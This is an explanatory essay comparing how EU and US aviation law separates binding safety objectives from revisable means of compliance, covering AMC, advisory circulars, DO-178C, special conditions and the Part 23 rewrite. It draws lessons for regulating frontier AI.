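# Binding Objectives with Revisable Compliance Methods: The Aviation Model and Frontier AI Regulation

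## How aviation separates what must be achieved from how to show it

In the European Union and the United States, binding aviation safety law states what an aircraft, airline or airport must achieve. The accepted ways of showing that it has been achieved (tests, analyses, development processes) are mostly in documents that the safety regulator publishes and can revise without going back to the legislature. A binding objective is a legal requirement that states the result and leaves the method open. A means of compliance is a method by which a firm shows that it meets such an objective.

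Article 11 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), the aviation statute usually known as the Basic Regulation, requires a manufacturer seeking approval for a new aircraft design to demonstrate, among other things, that the design has no feature making it "unsafe for operation". The article prescribes no test. Under Article 4, the European Commission, the member states and the Union's aviation agency must frame requirements around objectives "where possible", and must allow different means of meeting them. Thequalifier "where possible" leaves a good deal of discretion, and some aviation rules still prescribe a feature or a procedure.

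### The European levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs and prepares technical rules for the whole EU. Its web page *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)* sorts regulatory material into three levels because, according to EASA, the sector is too complex for a single kind of text.

The top level is the Basic Regulation, which the European Parliament and the Council, representing the member states' governments, adopted in 2018 to replace a 2008 version. Its annexes contain the broadest safety objectives, called "essential requirements", with those for airworthiness in Annex II. The airworthiness articles in EASA's *SECTION I* (2018) show that the Commission may amend even Annex II itself, by delegated act (a measure it adopts under a power given to it by the legislature), where technical, operational or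 scientific developments make that necessary. A similar power lets the Commission update the regulation's references to international noise and emissions standards. It used this power in February 2025 to bring in versions of those standards more than a year after they began to apply internationally on 1 January 2024.

The implementing rules, EASA's everyday name for the Commission's own regulations, sit below the statute and bind firms directly in every member state. EASA drafts them and sends them to the Commission as "opinions". If a draft contains technical rules, the Commission may not change its content without first coordinating with EASA. A committee of member-state representatives also votes on many of the rules.

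The lowest level consists of texts that EASA's Executive Director issues by decision, without a vote in Parliament or a Commission act. None of them binds the public at large. Certification specifications are technical standards for approving designs. Acceptable means of compliance (AMC) describe a way to meet a rule, and anyone who follows them gains a legal advantage. Guidance material only explains what the other texts mean.

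The lowest level still has a formal process. Article 115 of the European Union's regulation requires the agency to consult member states and interested parties and to answer them in writing. Under the rulemaking procedure of EASA (2022), the Executive Director must also assess the likely impact of a change, and outside experts who help draft it must declare their interests. The director may narrow the consultation, for instance if there is good reason to think it would yield no new insight, but must normally consult the agency's advisory bodies about doing so. The procedure sets no fixed length for any of these steps.

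### The American levels

In the United States, Congress passes the statute and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes binding regulations under it in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. To change a regulation, the FAA ordinarily publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule. Advisory circulars rank below regulations. Each describes "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with a regulation, which is the standard wording that FAA (2015) prescribes for its staff.

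An advisory circular is much easier to change than a regulation. FAA staff must give reviewers at least 30 days with a draft. They generally invite public comment, though no law requires it, and they don't have to announce the final version in the Federal Register. But staff generally may not use a circular to add, reduce or change a requirement, and the agency's lawyers train circular writers to avoid doing so by accident.

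Since 27 May 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) has also applied to the FAA, which is part of the department. It requires every guidance document to state prominently that it lacks the force of law and that firms may comply in more than one way. Where appropriate, the document must also describe several performance-based ways to comply. These provisions protect the separation between rule and method, but others make the method slower to revise. Guidance that officials expect to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or to raise novel legal or policy issues, now needs the Secretary of Transportation's approval and a review by the White House's regulatory office. A circular on an unfamiliar technology could easily fall into that category. The department had repealed an earlier version of these procedures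 in 2021, so how quickly methods can be revised depends partly on who holds office.

The two systems differ most over detailed design standards. The FAA puts them in binding regulations (Part 25 of Title 14 covers large aeroplanes), whereas EASA issues them as certification specifications.

| Level | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Basic Regulation: Parliament and Council; the Commission can amend some annexes | Act of Congress |
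| Binding rules | Implementing rules: the Commission, usually on an EASA opinion | Title 14 regulations: the FAA, after notice and comment |
| Detailed design standards | Certification specifications: EASA's Executive Director | Also Title 14 regulations |
| Accepted methods | AMC: EASA's Executive Director | Advisory circulars: the responsible FAA office |

### One airline, two routes

Suppose a European airline has to satisfy an implementing rule on how it runs its flights, and EASA has published an AMC for that rule. The airline can do what the AMC describes, and its competent authority, usually the national aviation authority, must then treat it as meeting the law. EASA's *What are alternative means of compliance (AltMoC)?* explains that this presumption of compliance spares the airline any further demonstration to the authority.

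The airline may prefer another method, perhaps because its equipment is newer than the AMC. It then proposes an alternative means of compliance (AltMoC) and loses the presumption of compliance. It has to supply evidence that its method meets the intent of the rule, and EASA says the burden of proof "rests fully with you". The airline cannot use the method until the authority approves it. Even changing the order of whole chapters in an operations manual counts as an alternative that needs approval, though rewording an AMC does not.

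*ARO.GEN.120 Means of compliance* sets out what the authority does next, in the version of the European procedure that the United Kingdom's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) now applies. Officials analyse the airline's documents and inspect the airline if they think it necessary. If the method satisfies the rules, they must notify the airline without undue delay. They must also keep procedures for limiting, amending or revoking an approval in case the method later proves not to comply.

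An approval covers one applicant, so a competitor that wants to use the same method must obtain its own. Authorities in other countries need not accept what the first authority accepted. In several fields, including air operations, the authority must report the alternative to EASA, which may turn it into a published AMC through the ordinary rulemaking process. The presumption of compliance extends to everyone only after that publication.

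So the published method is legally optional, but using it is cheaper than proving that an alternative complies. A firm that proposes an alternative pays for that proof, while its competitors can wait to see whether EASA adopts the result. Most firms will probably stay with the AMC unless the alternative saves them a good deal. The U.S. Department of Transportation recognises a similar pressure on firms, and now requires a good-faith cost estimate for guidance because firms may change their conduct and spend money to follow a document that does not bind them. An American airline that departs from an advisory circular must likewise satisfy the FAA another way. If it chooses the circular's method, it must follow that method "in all important respects".

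### How a specification comes to bind one applicant

In aircraft design, non-binding specifications can become compulsory for a single firm. Under EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications* and the provisions that follow it, the agency issues specifications detailed enough to show applicants the conditions for receiving a certificate. When a manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which approves a design, EASA draws up a certification basis, the list of requirements that the particular design must meet. The list consists of the applicable specifications in force on the date of application and any special conditions.

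EASA explains in *What is the status of 'Implementing Rules', 'Acceptable Means of Compliance' (AMC)* that specifications become binding "on an individual basis to the applicant" once they are part of an agreed certification basis. They remain non-binding for everyone else.

The manufacturer has some freedom in how it complies. It may choose to meet a newer specification, but it must then also meet any other new specification that is directly related, so it cannot pick only the convenient parts. If it cannot meet a specification literally, EASA may accept a substitute with compensating factors that provide an equivalent level of safety. EASA may also accept other means of showing compliance directly with the essential requirements of the Basic Regulation, which set the objectives behind the specifications.

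Special conditions address the opposite problem, where the specifications require too little. EASA writes them for a product with novel or unusual design features or an unconventional intended use, or where experience in service has revealed a hazard that the specifications do not cover. They must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing specifications. A regulator can therefore approve an unfamiliar product without first rewriting the standards for a whole class of aircraft, but it must decide what "equivalent" means for a technology it has seldom or never certified.

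American practice is similar, except that the standards on the list are already binding regulations. Under the eCFR's *§ 21.17 Designation of applicable regulations*, an applicant must generally meet the requirements in effect on the date of application and any special conditions the FAA prescribes. The preceding section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) provides for special conditions when a novel or unusual design feature makes the existing standards inadequate.

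Fixing the list at the date of application gives engineers a stable target for a project that takes years, but a better standard issued a month later does not automatically apply to the design. Both systems limit how far a design can fall behind current standards. An American application for a large aircraft lasts five years unless the FAA agrees to a longer period. A manufacturer that overruns must apply again or accept a later reference date. In Europe, the Commission can impose additional airworthiness requirements on designs that are already certified.

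### Why the arrangement interests people who write rules for AI

Frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, changes faster than legislation. Developers change how they train, test and safeguard these models within months, while a statute takes years to pass and years more to amend; the two versions of Europe's Basic Regulation are ten years apart. A law that named a particular safety test could oblige firms to keep running it long after it had stopped being very informative, but if the law named no test, firms and officials would have to argue each time over what counts as proof. Aviation suggests a middle way, in which the legislature fixes the result and a technically competent body maintains the accepted proofs. This combines what legal scholars call principle-based and rule-based regulation.

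Whether the split lets rules keep pace with technique depends on who writes the methods and when flexible guidance becomes fixed law. Sceptics worry about regulatory capture, where rules or their enforcement come to favour the regulated firms, and about rigidity, where a rule or method does not change when the technology or the evidence does.

Each case has to be checked for what is binding, who writes the method, who accepts it, and how long a revision takes, because official labels are a poor guide to all four. "Non-binding" specifications become binding on an applicant once they are part of its certification basis. EASA signs the AMC, but under the Basic Regulation, standards bodies and industry are expected to help develop the technical standards that serve as means of compliance. Acceptance can also rest with the applicant's side, since an approved design organisation may hold the privilege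 of issuing certain certificates itself. And even a text that one official can change with a signature may go unrevised for a long time. In November 2026 EASA published a rulemaking document on updating its accepted methods and guidance for drones. The subjects listed in its title included a technical specification from EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, in an edition dated January 2024.

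## Large aircraft: a short safety rule and the software standard beneath it

Section 25.1309 of Title 14, a regulation of a few hundred words, sets the general safety requirement for the systems on large aircraft in the United States, from hydraulic pumps to flight control computers. Its current text, from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires each catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and not to result from a single failure.

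A failure condition is the effect that one or more failures have on the aircraft and the people in it, such as the loss of all pitch control. It is catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA also defines "extremely improbable" in words: nobody should expect the condition to occur during the total operating life of all aircraft of that type. The ban on single failures is closer to a design rule than to an objective. Designers must assume that any one part can break on any flight, so the aircraft's safety cannot depend on a single component, however reliable.

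The European twin, CS 25.1309, is one of EASA's certification specifications and makes the same two demands.

### Where one in a billion comes from

Engineers who have to show that something is "extremely improbable" can find a figure in the guidance. In the FAA's advisory circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the phrase corresponds to an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, or about one occurrence in a billion hours. EASA's AMC for CS 25.1309 uses matching terms and values.

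An appendix to the circular traces the number to Concorde. In the 1960s British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated roughly that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, and concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. That limit applied to all catastrophic failure conditions added together, and the officials found it impractical to analyse every hazard on an aircraft and sum the results. So they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share:

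10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

None of the three inputs was a precise measurement, but the FAA adopted the British values in its first circular on the subject, in September 1982. It has kept them because aircraft designed with them, and with fail-safe principles, have proved acceptably safe in service. The figure has stayed the same even though airline accident rates have fallen considerably since the 1960s.

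The full scale ties each degree of harm to a permitted likelihood:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less, for reference only |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins; distress, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
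| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins; a few people seriously or fatally injured | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

A simple example shows how engineers use the scale. Suppose an aircraft has two independent computers for a vital function, losing both would be catastrophic, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail during the same one-hour flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit. Now suppose one computer can fail unnoticed and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours. On average, it will be out of action 0.5% of the time. The chance of losing both then rises to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the limit. These hidden faults, which engineers call latent failures, were a main reason for the 2024 revision of the rule.

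The FAA treats a good calculation as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence", and it does not help if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Data on component failures are also too imprecise for a sharp cut-off, so a result up to three times the limit can still pass. The limit is not an accident target either. If a type of aircraft flew 100 million hours and had 100 possible catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems would cause about ten disasters, which hardly fits the verbal definition. In practice, much of the assessment has to rest on the definition, the fail-safe principle and engineering judgement.

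An applicant who follows the circular has less protection than a European airline that follows an AMC. If the FAA learns that its own method would not achieve compliance in some circumstance, it may ask the applicant for more evidence.

### Thirty-six years between circulars

The FAA's previous circular on section 25.1309, dated June 1988, remained in force until 30 August 2024. The FAA had already asked an advisory committee in 1996 to harmonise the section with its European counterpart and revise the guidance for both. EASA included the resulting recommendations in the first edition of its specifications for large aircraft, in October 2003. Another working group reported in May 2010 on treating latent failures consistently, and EASA adopted its advice in January 2020. The FAA did not propose its own version until December 2022. It published the final rule in August 2024 and the new circular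 three days later.

Both agencies started from the same recommendations, so comparing them gives some evidence about the effects of layering. The text of 25.1309 is a regulation only in the United States, which probably explains part of the gap. However, EASA was issuing a new set of specifications in 2003 anyway, and it still needed almost a decade for the second set of changes. The FAA could in principle have revised its guidance sooner than the rule, but it revised the two as a package, so the guidance was delayed until the rule was ready.

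Meanwhile, the agency dealt with new flight control technology one project at a time, through special conditions and findings of equivalent safety. Manufacturers could still certify new designs under the old text, but they had to negotiate part of the standard for each one.

The 2024 rulemaking also moved a numerical limit from the proposed rule to the circular. Under the FAA's proposal, if a manufacturer could not practically eliminate a significant latent failure, the chance of that failure being present between inspections generally had to be 1 in 1,000 or less. The avionics maker Garmin objected that this limit would apply no matter how many further failures it took to cause harm, and suggested putting it in the circular as one way of complying. The FAA agreed, but kept a related 1-in-1,000 limit in the rule for a narrower case, where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and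 one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight.

Another change moved the content of a paragraph on mandatory methods of showing compliance from the regulation to the circular. The FAA also preferred the term "fault tolerance" to EASA's "redundancy", which readers might take as a requirement to install duplicate equipment. These changes were deliberate efforts to keep the rule focused on results. They also show how closely industry is involved in deciding what goes in the rule and what goes in the circular, since a manufacturer persuaded the FAA to move the number.

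### Software has no failure rate to measure

Probabilities of this kind suit parts that wear out or break at random, and software does neither. Given the same inputs and internal state, a program normally does the same thing every time. A mistake in the code can go unnoticed for years until particular circumstances trigger it. Every copy of the program contains the same mistake, so running it on two identical computers protects against a broken circuit but not against a coding error.

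Testing cannot provide the missing failure rate either. Confirming a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take on the order of a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on a single machine. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that no feasible amount of testing could establish such reliability for life-critical software.

The FAA's circular gives a related reason for changing method. In a complex system, engineers may be unable to determine all possible states, or may need an impractical number of tests to cover them. The FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous the work must be.

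For software, the circular refers manufacturers to a second one, AC 20-115D, which recognises DO-178C as an acceptable method. DO-178C is a consensus standard, meaning a technical standard that a committee of industry, regulators and others writes in a private standards body. RTCA, an American non-profit, wrote it jointly with EUROCAE. EASA recognises the same text through an AMC of its own. Two government circulars therefore connect the words "extremely improbable" to a document that programmers use in their daily work and that RTCA sells.

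The manufacturer begins by listing what could go wrong with each function of the aircraft and how bad the result would be. The severity determines the software level:

| Software level | Worst effect of a malfunction | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Each condition must be shown to affect the decision by itself |
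| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Each decision must come out both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Each statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

An objective in DO-178C describes what must be true of the finished work, for example that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. The developer chooses the activities and supplies the evidence. The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, coding, testing, version control and quality assurance. Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, and most of the extra effort at level A goes into independent checks and more demanding tests. The number of objectives drops sharply at level D, where most of the checks on detailed design and code disappear.

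For example, suppose a program deploys the spoilers, the panels that reduce lift after landing, if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot has pulled a lever or the wheels are spinning. At level C, one test that makes the program run the instruction to deploy the spoilers is enough. Level B needs at least two tests, one in which the spoilers deploy and one in which they don't. At level A, the developer must show that changing any one of the three conditions alone can change the outcome. Four well-chosen tests can show this, whereas testing every combination would take eight. With ten conditions, eleven tests can be enough, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

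Developers must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and account for any code that no requirement calls for. Requirements can't be matched line by line to a trained neural network in this way, which is the main reason DO-178C fits machine learning badly.

### Four editions in 29 years

RTCA published the first DO-178 in 1982, the same year the FAA issued its first circular on 25.1309. The standard described good practice in fairly general terms and made the amount of verification depend on whether a function was critical, essential or non-essential. DO-178A, published in 1985, covered development and testing more systematically and defined three numbered software levels.

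DO-178B, from December 1992, was the largest change. The committee rebuilt the standard around objectives, introduced levels A to E and set the testing criteria for each. The standard itself now separated result from method, since developers had to meet the objectives but had a good deal of freedom in how.

DO-178C appeared in December 2011. The committee kept the structure, clarified wording that had caused disputes and raised the number of level A objectives from 66 to 71. It also published a separate document on qualifying software tools and three supplements, on model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to verify a program). Each supplement adapts the objectives to its technique without requiring a new edition of the core text.

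Nineteen years passed between DO-178B and DO-178C, and the FAA did not recognise the new edition until July 2013. Object-oriented programming had been common in other industries since the 1990s. A manufacturer could use it on an aircraft before 2011, but had to agree with certification officials on how to show that it was safe. The slow pace may be partly deliberate. Aircraft makers and their suppliers sit on the committee, and each new objective requires them to adopt new tools, training and paperwork. Stable objectives are also useful because an aircraft takes years to develop and stays in service for decades.

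### Does DO-178C measure safety?

Critics have long objected that the standard checks how carefully people developed the software more than how safe the software is. A committee of the US National Research Council argued in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) that following a good process is not enough, and that developers should state explicit claims about a system and support them with evidence. In work published in 2015, Michael Holloway of NASA found that DO-178C does not directly explain how its objectives add up to safe software, and he had to reconstruct the argument from the text. There is also no agreed conversion between the levels and the probability scale, so meeting 71 objectives does not show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours.

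The objection is partly unfair, because many of the objectives concern the product. Reviewers examine the requirements and code, and testers run the program. The stronger objection is that a program can meet every objective and still be unsafe if its requirements are flawed. DO-178C checks that a program does what its requirements specify, and leaves the safety of those requirements to a separate process for the whole aircraft.

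Something similar happened in October 2008, when a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched nose-down off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one sensor unit had sent false spikes of data in a pattern that the flight control computers' algorithm could not handle. Nobody had foreseen this gap in the design, which was older than DO-178C. The Bureau knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours of A330 and A340 aircraft.

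Defenders reply that, over several decades, investigators have not attributed any fatal airliner crash to code that failed to meet its requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the software did what Boeing had specified, but the specification relied on wrong assumptions about pilots. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International who has questioned why the method works, accepts that it has worked well for conventional flight software.

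The record is good evidence that aircraft certification as a whole keeps coding errors from killing people. It is weaker evidence for DO-178C in particular, because airliners also have backup systems, conservative designs and trained crews, and no one has run the same fleet without the standard. The record also comes from software whose basic techniques changed slowly, which gave engineers time to learn from incidents.

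### When no rule foresaw the technology

The safety criteria in section 25.1309 date from 1970, but they are broad enough to cover systems that nobody had thought of then. Many other rules in Part 25 are more specific, and some contain assumptions that don't hold for a new technology. When that happens, the FAA writes special conditions for the design.

The Brazilian manufacturer Embraer encountered such an assumption with an automated take-off system for its E195-E2, a jet with up to 146 seats. According to Airways Magazine's *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff*, the system engages when the pilots push the thrust levers to the take-off position. It raises the nose at the right speed and controls pitch and bank in the initial climb. The pilots keep the aircraft on the centreline during the ground roll, with some help from the system. Embraer expects that more consistent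 take-offs will let airlines carry more fuel or payload from short runways.

Existing take-off rules allow for differences in how human pilots raise the nose. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*, describes them as presuming manual flight. An automatic system varies too, but for other reasons, such as inaccurate sensors and tolerances in its own design. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System*, reports the conditions that the agency proposed on 27 October 2026 to fill the gap:

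- If an engine fails, the take-off distance must stay within the distance published in the flight manual, even after allowing for the expected variations in the system.
- With both engines working, the system may not add more than 1% to the applicable take-off distance.
- Embraer must show that the system does not give the aircraft unsafe flight characteristics, including when it is out of trim.

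These conditions keep the aim of the old rules, that the aircraft takes off within the distance the crew has planned for. They change the source of error that the manufacturer must account for, but don't specify which sensors Embraer must use or how it must write the software. In that respect, a special condition can be as much a binding objective as the rule it supplements, though the 1% limit is very exact.

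Embraer had applied to add the system to its type certificate in December 2021, almost five years before the FAA's proposal. That interval includes the company's development and testing, so it overstates the time officials needed to write the conditions. Brazil's regulator moved somewhat faster, publishing a similar special condition in September 2026, and Embraer announced the Brazilian certification on 30 November. Ryan (2026), in *Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification*, notes that the American comment period had closed three days earlier, while the FAA's conditions were still only proposed. The delay matters commercially because the American airline Avelo cited the system as one reason for ordering 50 of the jets, with deliveries originally due to begin in the first half of 2027.

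The FAA often issues special conditions repeatedly for the same subject, even though they are meant for unusual designs. One example is a system that automatically raises the thrust of the remaining engine when another fails during take-off. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003) covered such a system on Embraer's ERJ-170, and the agency issued conditions for one on the ERJ 190 two years later. In 2021 it issued conditions for a Mitsubishi jet, and the notice on the Department of Transportation's website still described the system as a "novel or unusual design feature". Part 25 already had an appendix on such systems, but it evidently did not cover everything manufacturers wanted to do with them.

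Some special conditions eventually become general rules. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2005) for the ERJ 190 also covered how electronic systems affect loads on the aircraft's structure. EASA added a general standard on that subject in December 2005, and the FAA added one in 2024. The ERJ 190 conditions covered flight without normal electrical power too, a subject included in a broader proposal the FAA published on 26 June 2026.

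*FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) describes an FAA plan to write frequently issued exemptions and special conditions into Part 25 and reduce the need for findings of equivalent safety. Most of the changes cover familiar subjects, such as emergency exit lighting, lavatory fire protection, medical stretchers and executive jet interiors. Several would bring the FAA's rules closer to EASA's. According to the FAA, the proposal would cut the cost and time of certification while maintaining or improving safety, since applicants would no longer have to supply extra data and wait for an individual analysis.

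Manufacturers would know the requirements before they start designing, and competitors would all face the same ones, but the FAA would have less room to adjust. If a special condition turns out badly, the agency can write the next applicant's differently. Changing Part 25 takes another rulemaking, and the revision of 25.1309 shows how long that can take. For lavatories and stretchers this is probably worthwhile, because the technology is settled and the agency has seen many cases. But it has seen only one case of automated take-off, so a general rule written now would mostly describe Embraer's design.

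## Small aeroplanes: replacing detailed rules with accepted industry standards

The FAA keeps most of its detailed design standards for large aircraft in binding regulations, but it removed most of the detail from its rules for small ones in a single rulemaking in December 2016. These rules are in Part 23 of Title 14, which covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum take-off weight of up to 19,000 pounds (about 8,600 kg), from two-seat trainers to light business jets. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) replaced Part 23's prescriptive design requirements with performance-based ones. Most of the detail is now in consensus standards that the FAA accepts, often with changes.

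### Why light aircraft kept old equipment

Manufacturers and pilots' groups had complained for years that Part 23 made certification too expensive, and that the expense kept safer equipment out of light aircraft. Many of its prescriptive rules required specific features that were normal when officials wrote them, so a firm with something better had to negotiate a special condition or a similar exception. An airliner manufacturer can spread that cost over a large, valuable fleet, but a firm selling a few dozen four-seaters a year can't. Meanwhile, people who built their own aircraft, which need no type certificate, were fitting inexpensive electronic flight displays that the owner of a factory-built Cessna could not legally install.

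The old rules also sorted aeroplanes by weight and engine type, which worked while heavy or turbine-powered aeroplanes were usually fast and complex. But a small, simple aeroplane with a turbine had to meet requirements intended for much more complex aircraft.

Congress largely accepted the complaint. In the *Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013* (2013), it found that the average small American aeroplane was 40 years old and attributed the shortage of new designs to regulatory barriers. The Act became law on 27 November 2013 and gave the FAA until 15 December 2015 to issue a final rule. NBAA (2013), the association for business aviation, welcomed the Act and criticised "arbitrary hurdles" in the old standards. The new rule was to follow the recommendations of an advisory committee that included industry. The usual slogan was "twice the safety at half the cost". According to *Part 23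 Rewrite Approved by Congress, Awaits President's Signature* (2013), from EAA, an association of recreational pilots and aircraft builders, the committee had designed its package to double the safety of general aviation, which is roughly all civil flying outside the airlines.

The FAA missed the deadline by about a year. It published the proposal in March 2016 and accepted comments until 13 May, according to *Understanding Part 23 Rewrite*, a guide from AOPA, the main American pilots' association. The final rule appeared on 30 December and took effect in August 2017.

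The FAA was able to remove some of the obstacles without a new regulation. In February 2014 it simplified its approval of angle-of-attack indicators, which show a pilot how close the wing is to stalling. A manufacturer could get approval by certifying that its device met a consensus standard. In April 2016 the agency let owners of some Cessnas and Pipers install one of the electronic displays that amateur builders had been using. The old Part 23 was still in force both times, so the FAA's approval practice had been part of the problem.

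### A roll time moves out of the rule

One requirement on how quickly an aeroplane must be able to roll after take-off shows what the rewrite changed:

| Text | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Old section 23.157 | From a steady turn banked at 30°, the aeroplane must roll through 60° into the opposite turn within 5 seconds if it weighs 6,000 pounds or less. Heavier aeroplanes have (W + 500) ÷ 1,300 seconds, up to a maximum of 10, where W is the weight in pounds. |
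| New section 23.2135 | The aeroplane must be controllable and manoeuvrable in all phases of flight without exceptional piloting skill, alertness or strength. |
| Method the FAA accepted in 2018 | An ASTM standard on handling, in which the FAA replaced the roll times with its own: 5 seconds for most aeroplanes, and the old formula for those that weigh over 6,000 pounds and carry more than six passengers. |

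The new objective can apply to an aeroplane with unfamiliar controls, for which the old manoeuvre might be a poor test. But an engineer can't time "exceptional skill", so the compliance method again sets a time limit for the manoeuvre. An aeroplane of 8,600 pounds with nine passengers is allowed 7 seconds, as it was before. In 2026 the FAA accepted a later edition of the same handling standard without correcting it, presumably because the committee had by then adopted times the FAA found acceptable.

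The detail therefore moved from the regulations into the design standards that applicants use. The FAA's *Part 23 Amdt 23-64 Implementation Procedures Guide* describes these standards as having "the same level of detail as prescriptive regulations". The rewrite of Part 23 changed who drafts that detail and the process for revising it.

It also replaced the categories based on weight and engine type with four levels based on the number of passenger seats. Level 1 covers aeroplanes with at most one, level 2 those with two to six, level 3 those with seven to nine, and level 4 those with ten to 19. The rule separately distinguishes low-speed from high-speed aeroplanes.

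### A duty to use an accepted method

Section 23.2010, reproduced in the FAA's *Accepted means of compliance* (2016), connects the new objectives to the standards. An applicant "must comply with this part using a means of compliance" that the FAA Administrator has accepted. The method may include consensus standards, but no particular standard is compulsory. A manufacturer can choose a method the FAA has already accepted for general use or submit its own. The FAA's *AC 23.2010-1*, an advisory circular on this section, adds that acceptance depends on whether a method suits the particular aeroplane or technology.

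The main supplier of methods is ASTM International, an American standards body whose Committee F44 covers general aviation aircraft. The committee's central document, F3264, *Standard Specification for Normal Category Aeroplanes Certification* (2025), is largely a list of the ASTM standards that an applicant can use for each section of Part 23. For "stall speed", for example, it lists a standard on aircraft performance. It includes only standards that the committee considers "mature enough for general application" and has agreed to propose to aviation authorities.

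Industry plays a large part in this work. AOPA has belonged to Committee F44 since it began, and credits the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) with leading the effort to overhaul Part 23. FAA staff also take part in drafting. The U.S. Congress anticipated the risk of a one-sided committee, since the Act defines a standards body as one that is transparent, considers "a balanced set of interests" and provides for appeals. Pilots and manufacturers disagree on some things but share an interest in cheaper aircraft. Passengers and people on the ground seldom have the time or expertise to attend committee meetings.

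### The first acceptance

When the new rule took effect, the FAA had not yet accepted any ASTM standard for general use. For more than eight months, applicants relied mainly on the old requirements, most of which the FAA accepted as one way to comply. The FAA's *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2018), published on 11 May, listed 63 means of compliance, each for a different section of Part 23, based on 30 ASTM standards. The FAA accepted 46 of these means as ASTM had published them and 17 with its own changes.

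Some of the changes only corrected the index. Others added safety requirements or supplied a missing method by referring to the old rule. The FAA also warned that the accepted standards still did not cover runaway powered trim, in which the trim system moves a control surface without the pilot's command. An applicant whose aeroplane had powered trim had to add a method for this, and could use the relevant paragraph of the old Part 23.

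Two sections had no accepted method in 2018, one on how aircraft systems interact with the structure and one on seaplane buoyancy. In *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2020), the FAA reviewed 35 standards and raised coverage to 65 sections, all of Part 23 except its three introductory ones. AIN's *FAA accepts second set part 23 consensus standards* (2020) reported that GAMA, which had been "deeply involved" in the rewrite, praised this.

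### What the FAA accepted, changed and refused in 2026

On 18 November 2026 the FAA accepted the latest edition, F3264-25, again for 65 sections. That figure slightly overstates what the ASTM standard covers. The standard has no method for buoyancy, so the FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), which sets out the agency's decision on each standard, still lists three sections of the old rule for seaplane designers to use.

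That document covers 50 standards. The FAA accepted 32 without specific changes, accepted 16 with changes, and declined to accept two for general use. It also replaced "shall" with "must" in every standard. The changes to the 16 concern their scope as well as their engineering.

Nine of the standards contain tables showing which requirements apply to which kinds of aeroplane. The FAA rejected all the tables and reserved those decisions for its own Policy and Standards Division. Industry can propose the content of a requirement but can't exempt a class of aeroplanes from it. The drawback is that a manufacturer may not know from the published documents alone which requirements it will have to meet.

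The FAA also restricted several simplified ways of calculating the loads on an aeroplane's structure. It allows most of them only for low-speed aeroplanes at levels 1 and 2, and one only at level 1. An applicant that uses any of the three main methods must use all three in full, so it can't select only the most favourable parts. The FAA had imposed almost the same restrictions on an earlier edition in 2018. The FAA and ASTM still differed after eight years of working together on the committee, perhaps because ASTM also writes for authorities in other countries, which may accept the broader version.

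The FAA also changed some of the safety limits for stalls. In stalls below 25,000 feet, normal use of the controls must be able to keep the aeroplane from rolling or changing heading by more than 20°, which is looser than the 15° the old Part 23 allowed in a wings-level stall. The limit for turning stalls is generally stricter. The old rule let an aeroplane roll up to 30° past level into the opposite bank, or 60° in more abrupt turning stalls, but the new method generally allows no roll past level. The FAA says it is tailoring the standards to loss of control at low altitude, which is behind most loss-of-control accidents in these aeroplanes. The limits are now in an accepted method, so the agency could change them without amending Part 23.

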